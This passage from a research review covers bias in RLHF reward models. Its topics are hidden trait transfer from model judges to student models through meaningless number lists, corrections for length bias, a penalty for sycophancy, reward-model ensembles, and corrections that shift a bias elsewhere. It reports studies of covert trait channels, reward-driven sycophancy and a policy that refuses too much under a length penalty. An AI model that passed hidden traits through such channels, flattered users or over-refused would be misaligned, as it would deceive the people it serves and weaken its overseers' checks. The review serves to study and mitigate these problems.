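Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and the trait can be lost at any of them.

1. **Emission:** the judge's animal has to affect its scores. Judges that favoured elephants, for example, gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with "elephant". With numbers, the animal changed whether the judge favoured larger or smaller ones.
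2. **Absorption:** the extra points have to go to lists that move this particular student toward the animal when training makes them more probable.
3. **Transfer:** the small pushes have to accumulate over 80 training steps, although the student's lists and its response to them keep changing.
4. **Behaviour:** the change has to reach the form in which the student would name an animal in an answer.

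For the first training step, emission and absorption combine in one formula:

change in preference ≈ learning rate × sum over lists of d × k

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' rescaled scores for a list. The other factor, k, measures how far making that list more probable would move the student toward the first judge's animal. Suppose d is +0.1 and k is +2 for one list, and d is −0.1 and k is −1 for another. The products add up to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the student moves toward the animal. If the first judge gave its extra points to the second list instead, the student would move away by the same amount. If d and k were unrelated, the products would cancel on average.

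This is a covariance, like the one Shapira and colleagues use to predict sycophancy. But they multiply the reward by a visible property of the answer, such as whether it endorses a false belief. In Kim and Choi's formula, the second factor depends on the student's weights, and nobody can determine it from the text.

The formula describes only the first step well. Across 35 cells, the alignment between d and k before training correlated at 0.49 with the eventual transfer, so it is a useful but imperfect guide. In some cells the alignment appeared or reversed during training.

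Replacing "You love elephants" with "You hate elephants" in the instruction largely preserved the judge's preference for certain number sizes. Most of the signal came from naming the animal rather than from the stated attitude toward it.

### Removing the trait, and removing the size of the scores

To test whether the judge's animal caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into a shared part and a part that differed between them:

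reward = shared part + α × difference

The reward is the ordinary score when α = 1. At α = 0, both students receive the same reward, which still teaches the format but contains nothing specific to either animal. In the two cells tested, setting α to 0 removed the transfer, though the policy moved as far from its starting point as before. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few percent of its variance.

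The researchers also replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values from −3.5 to +3.5, which kept the order of the lists but discarded the distances between their scores. This made no detectable difference to transfer in the same two cells, so the trait could travel through the order alone, without graded scores.

With only eight pairs of runs per cell, this test could have missed a moderate difference. A ranking of eight lists also holds about 15 bits of information, since there are 40,320 possible orders, while a hard label for a pair holds one bit.

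However, one bit per pair can be enough to pass on a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used a biased model judge to choose preferred and rejected lists from a neutral student's own output. Training on those choices moved the student toward the judge's favourite animal. These labels isolated the judge's bias unusually well, because the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's score before choosing the winner. In Kim and Choi's design, such a subtraction would remove at least 96 percent of the judge's effect on the scores. Judges that answered in text, as most model judges do, gave weaker and inconsistent results.

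### Judges from other model families

Kim and Choi also used judges from a different model family. These judges' animals still affected their scores in 45 of the 46 valid cells, but none met the standard for transfer. The 16 combinations with larger judges (8 billion parameters) also failed to meet it, even though some of those judges came from the student's own family.

The judges gave their extra points to different lists. When scoring the same lists, the part of any replacement judge's scores due to the animal had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the same part of the scores from the student's own judge. A replacement judge could therefore have an equally strong preference without moving the student in a consistent direction.

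The researchers also tried traits of more practical importance, using judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. The students again wrote only meaningless lists, and the judges again came from the student's own model. By the end of training, six of twelve cells showed an effect on how the student described its own manner. Four moved toward the judge's trait and two moved away from it, so the transmission was not faithful even in direction. The student's implied choices between two descriptions moved toward the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

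### Visible biases and human labellers

A policy can pick up a bias toward length or sycophancy without a hidden channel. If a judge favours long answers, the winning answers are longer, and a policy can learn this from hard labels whatever its starting weights. The judge can be an unrelated model or a human.

A sycophantic judge could also influence the policy in a hidden way, for example by giving slightly higher scores to certain numbers or phrases in answers that neither agree nor disagree with the user. Kim and Choi found small effects for rudeness and harshness, which suggests that this hidden influence would usually matter much less than the judge's visible preference for agreement. A bias as strong as the one Bharadwaj and colleagues found in general language models reaches the policy through the content of the answers.

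Human annotators share no weights with the student, so an annotator who loves owls has no reason to favour the lists of numbers that an owl-loving copy of the student would write. The annotator may still favour answers that mention owls, but that preference is visible in the text, and other people can check for it. The experiments with unrelated models suggest that any less visible preference would be weak or absent in human labels, though these experiments did not test people.

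Developers often build a reward model trained on human choices from the same pretrained model as the policy. Its scores could then contain accidental preferences that the annotators never had and that happen to match the policy's weights. Rounding the scores would not reliably remove these preferences, because the ranking of the answers can also carry them. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Kim and Choi's judges scored lists by their probability, whereas a reward model learns its scores from comparisons.

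Using a reward model from a different family would probably weaken this hidden influence. It would not reduce length bias, because two unrelated reward models that both favour long answers give extra points to the same answers.

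## Correcting the reward before the policy learns from it

Switching to another reward model does not help with a bias that most reward models share, but developers may be able to measure the bias and subtract it. This seems easier with scores than with hard labels. If a reward model gives long answers 0.5 points too much, developers can subtract 0.5 from the score of every long answer. In hard labels, the same bias appears only as some extra wins for longer answers, scattered over thousands of pairs. The hard part is knowing how much of the reward for length is a mistake.

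### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length, then subtract it:

corrected lead of B over A = original lead − (average score near B's length − average score near A's length)

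In the Great Wall pair, B leads by 1.2 points. If answers of about 300 words score 0.9 points more on average than answers of about 50 words, B's corrected lead is 0.3 points. The researchers smooth these averages with a regression that gives more weight to answers of nearly the same length and less to outliers. The method requires no retraining or new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

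Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Subtracting a fixed 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.21. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty was too weak for some and made others score short answers higher. Together, the two corrections raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points.

Huang and colleagues also used DPO to train policies. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the policies were trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Correcting the scores before picking those answers raised the policies' length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model. The training used only which answer in each pair scored higher, so correcting the scores can help even when the policy doesn't learn from their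 exact values.

The method assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average. If 0.4 of the 0.9 points in the example reflect useful detail, the correction removes those points too. Developers can apply only part of the correction, but the scores don't show how large that part should be.

The bonus may also not grow steadily with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve instead of the straight line that some earlier methods assume. Lamparth and colleagues, citing this paper, report that an uncorrected reward model's scores levelled off beyond about 100 tokens, so a fixed penalty per word would penalize long answers too much. The curved correction raised length-adjusted win rates and shortened answers in all seven settings tested.

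### Separating length from quality during training

Developers can also train the reward model to separate length from quality. Lamparth and colleagues describe ODIN, a method by Chen and colleagues in which the reward model has two outputs. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the policy learns only from the second. That output had almost no correlation with length on new pairs and was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model. At equal length, policies trained on it scored higher than those trained on ordinary rewards.

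A later test was less favourable to ODIN. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with ODIN on WebGPT and compared it with one trained on uncorrected rewards. The ODIN policy won 28 percent of comparisons and lost 31 percent, although its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261).

Bu and colleagues object to the assumption behind such corrections, that length should never count. Both ODIN and balancing the training data more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Their own method keeps the length output and learns how much it should count for each prompt:

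score = quality + weight(prompt) × length score

The reward can then favor longer answers to requests for a detailed guide but not to yes-or-no questions. The resulting policy won 37 percent of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28 percent, and its answers were 228 tokens long. This result comes from a single training run, and the method needs enough examples of both kinds of prompt to learn the weights.

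### A penalty for agreement

A program can count words, but someone has to judge whether an answer endorses a false belief. If that judgment is available, Shapira and colleagues show how large a penalty for agreement should be. On prompts that convey a false belief, they change the reward to

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

where agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy is

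λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

As before, M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the uncorrected optimum among all those no more sycophantic than the reference model.

Suppose again that agreement wins 60 percent of comparisons and the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time. A penalty of 0.41 points then keeps the rate at 20 percent. Without it, the rate would rise to 27 percent at β = 1 or 94 percent at β = 0.1. In general the penalty, λ, depends on β. In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer scores 1 and a tenth of corrections score 3, λ is 0.40 at β = 2 and zero at β = 0.5, because strong optimization already favours the best corrections. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira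 and colleagues also derive a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average.

The penalty does not reduce sycophancy below the reference model's level, and the paper that proposed it did not test it by training a policy. The paper cites a similar penalty that Papadatos and Freedman tested, which used a simple classifier on the reward model's internal activations to detect sycophancy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, best-of-N selection with one reward model made feedback on poems more sycophantic without that penalty and less sycophantic with it. Papadatos and Freedman did not report whether the selected feedback was otherwise good.

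The detector's errors matter more as optimization gets stronger. Suppose it misses one in ten agreeing answers, so those answers keep their 0.41-point advantage. The policy's rate of agreement rises from 20 to only 21 percent at β = 1, but to 62 percent at β = 0.1, mostly through answers that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues expect such errors in practice, because users often imply their beliefs through selective framing and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from mild endorsement.

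### Combining several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can reduce errors that nobody has identified. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on pairs of answers similar to their training data. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from the answers they were trained on.

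The researchers combined five reward models by taking the mean or median score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

ensemble score = average score − standard deviation

If one reward model gives an off-topic answer 2 points and the other four give it 0, the average is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.8 and the ensemble score is −0.4. If all five give a long answer 0.5 points it doesn't deserve, the standard deviation is zero and the ensemble score is still 0.5. Because the Bradley–Terry model does not fix the overall level of the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues also added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero. Without this penalty, a median across reward models would have no clear meaning.

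Ensembles produced better policies than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did best. But they did not remove the errors that all members shared. Policies trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote ones that were too short, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic ensemble avoided the length problem only because they had deliberately given its members different length biases.

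Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one network with several outputs, or several small LoRA adapters on the same network. The members of these ensembles share their pretraining, so based on Eisenstein and colleagues' results, they are likely to share more of their errors than separately pretrained models.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

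Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can strengthen another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and a public reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
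| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers but also made the policy wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty did not increase errors or confidence. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers having less room for doubts and qualifications, and to reward models already tending to score confident answers higher. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

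The experiment is better evidence that a length penalty can do harm than that removing a length bias does harm. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because answers were capped at 256 tokens during training. The strongest penalty made the average answer 22 tokens shorter than it was before training, so it did more than cancel a bias. The loss of accuracy also varied between runs, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent, and the researchers tested only one policy and one reward model. They do cite similar evidence from Miao and colleagues, whose policies still deteriorated late in training under a length penalty, by refusing too much.

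A simple model shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose a reward gives L points per unit of length, and the features of the reference model's answers vary along bell curves. Removing the length bonus then changes the average of any other feature by

change in feature = −L × Cov(length, feature) / β

If longer answers are less confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. With L = 0.2, a covariance of −0.5 and β = 0.1, confidence rises by 1 unit, even though the reward's weight on confidence has not changed. If longer answers are more accurate, the same formula implies that accuracy falls.

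A penalty on length might also favour sycophantic responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 model responses to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

Because the covariance depends on the reference model, tests on a fixed set of answers cannot predict whether a correction will improve the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference models for one reward model and one correction. Every possible test on the fixed answers gives the same result for all four, but the correction improves two of the resulting policies and harms the other two. Measuring the policies' own answers with and without the correction is enough to distinguish these cases, if the measurements include the features that might shift. None of the 30 published corrections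 they surveyed came with all these measurements.

They also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration with five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt. With the answers to all general instructions pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But each model chooses only among answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers to general instructions, and all five preferred longer answers to mathematics problems. For general instructions, the calibration made the selected answers slightly worse with two reward models and slightly better with two others. With one reward model, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

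A likely reason is that the calibration averages scores across prompts. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not affect the policy, but it changes the average score for answers of each length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend corrections that ignore such constants. They also tested a method that compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's activations that separates them, and removes it. This improved the selected answers with four of the five reward models and made them worse with the fifth.

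### The same corrections on hard labels

Most of these remedies have a version for hard labels, so they are not a clear advantage of scores.

| Remedy | Version for hard labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length correction | Add a length term to the DPO loss | Also removes justified preferences for detail |
| Agreement penalty | Add an agreement term to the DPO loss | Misses agreement that the detector misses |
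| Ensemble | Let several reward models vote on doubtful labels | Keeps errors that all the models share |
| Balancing | Drop or reweight pairs until longer answers win half the time | Also removes justified preferences for detail |
| Changing labels during training | Designed for hard labels | Keeps biases that appear in many pairs |

Balancing is the simplest correction. If the longer answer wins 55 percent of the pairs, giving a weight of 1.22 to each pair the shorter answer won makes the totals equal. When Bu and colleagues balanced their data, however, the reward model lost 3.2 points of accuracy. The resulting policy wrote answers of 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. It lost 45 percent of its comparisons with the uncorrected policy and won 25 percent. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results. Their policy trained on balanced data was preferred over the standard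 one in 57 percent of comparisons on one dataset and 44 percent on another.

A more direct method puts the subtraction inside the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m + α × (winner's length − loser's length))

Here m is the policy's implicit reward gap and α is the assumed bonus per unit of length. The added term accounts for the part of the winner's lead that comes from length, so the policy only has to learn the rest. Lamparth and colleagues note that, under ideal conditions, the result is the same as training on a reward with α subtracted per unit of length. In practice, Park and colleagues found that the correction shortened answers, but in one summarization setting the win rate fell from about 56 to 45 percent. On the trained policies' own answers, length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

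Scores make a bias easier to measure. A developer can lengthen an answer without changing its content and see how much its score rises, whereas detecting a small bias in human choices takes hundreds of votes. This test measures only how much length affects the score. People still have to judge how much it should, whichever kind of label the policy learns from.

### Labels that change during training

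Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, address a different problem, in which a rare answer wins or loses by chance. Their method starts from the recorded hard label and gradually moves it toward the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy:

target label = (q − share of losses) / (share of wins − share of losses)

new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γ × target label

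Here q is the policy's current probability that the recorded winner wins, and γ sets how fast the label moves. With only one vote, the target is q. Suppose the policy gives two answers equal chances of winning, so q = 0.5, and γ is 0.1. If the pair is too rare to move the policy much, its label falls from 1 to 0.56 after 20 updates, and the pair has almost no further effect. If many votes support the label, the policy learns from them before the label can move toward q. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a simplified model in which every answer has its own parameter.

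Adding these labels to the paper's own preference-training method raised length-adjusted win rates by 2.0 to 3.6 points in four settings. The technique needs no reward model, but it protects only against chance patterns in the data. A preference for longer answers appears across thousands of pairs, so the policy would still learn it.

### When scores are likely to help

The evidence suggests four conditions that developers can check before training on a reward model's scores. One is calibration, which means that the model's win probabilities should match how often people prefer each answer in comparisons it has not seen. Developers should check pairs where the longer answer scores higher separately from pairs where the shorter one does, so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

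The reward model should also score features such as length no higher than people do. Developers can test this as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, with pairs of answers that differ in one feature. If people give longer answers a bonus of 0.2 points and the reward model gives them 0.5, subtracting only the extra 0.3 preserves people's own preference. People's votes are the wrong standard for answers that agree with false beliefs, so developers should check those answers against the facts.

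These checks need to cover the kinds of answers the policy will produce. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a correlation of only 0.61 with the performance of policies trained on them. Developers can do a short training run, collect human choices on the new answers and repeat the tests. Growing disagreement between separately pretrained reward models is also a warning sign, and it takes less work to check. Lamparth and colleagues advise measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's answers, and using at least two different reference models.

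Finally, optimization should be weak enough that the remaining errors have little effect. An error multiplies an answer's odds by less than 1.5 if it is smaller than about 0.4 points at β = 1, or about 0.04 points at β = 0.1. Detecting an error of 0.4 points takes about 100 human votes on equally good answers, while detecting one of 0.04 points takes about 10,000.
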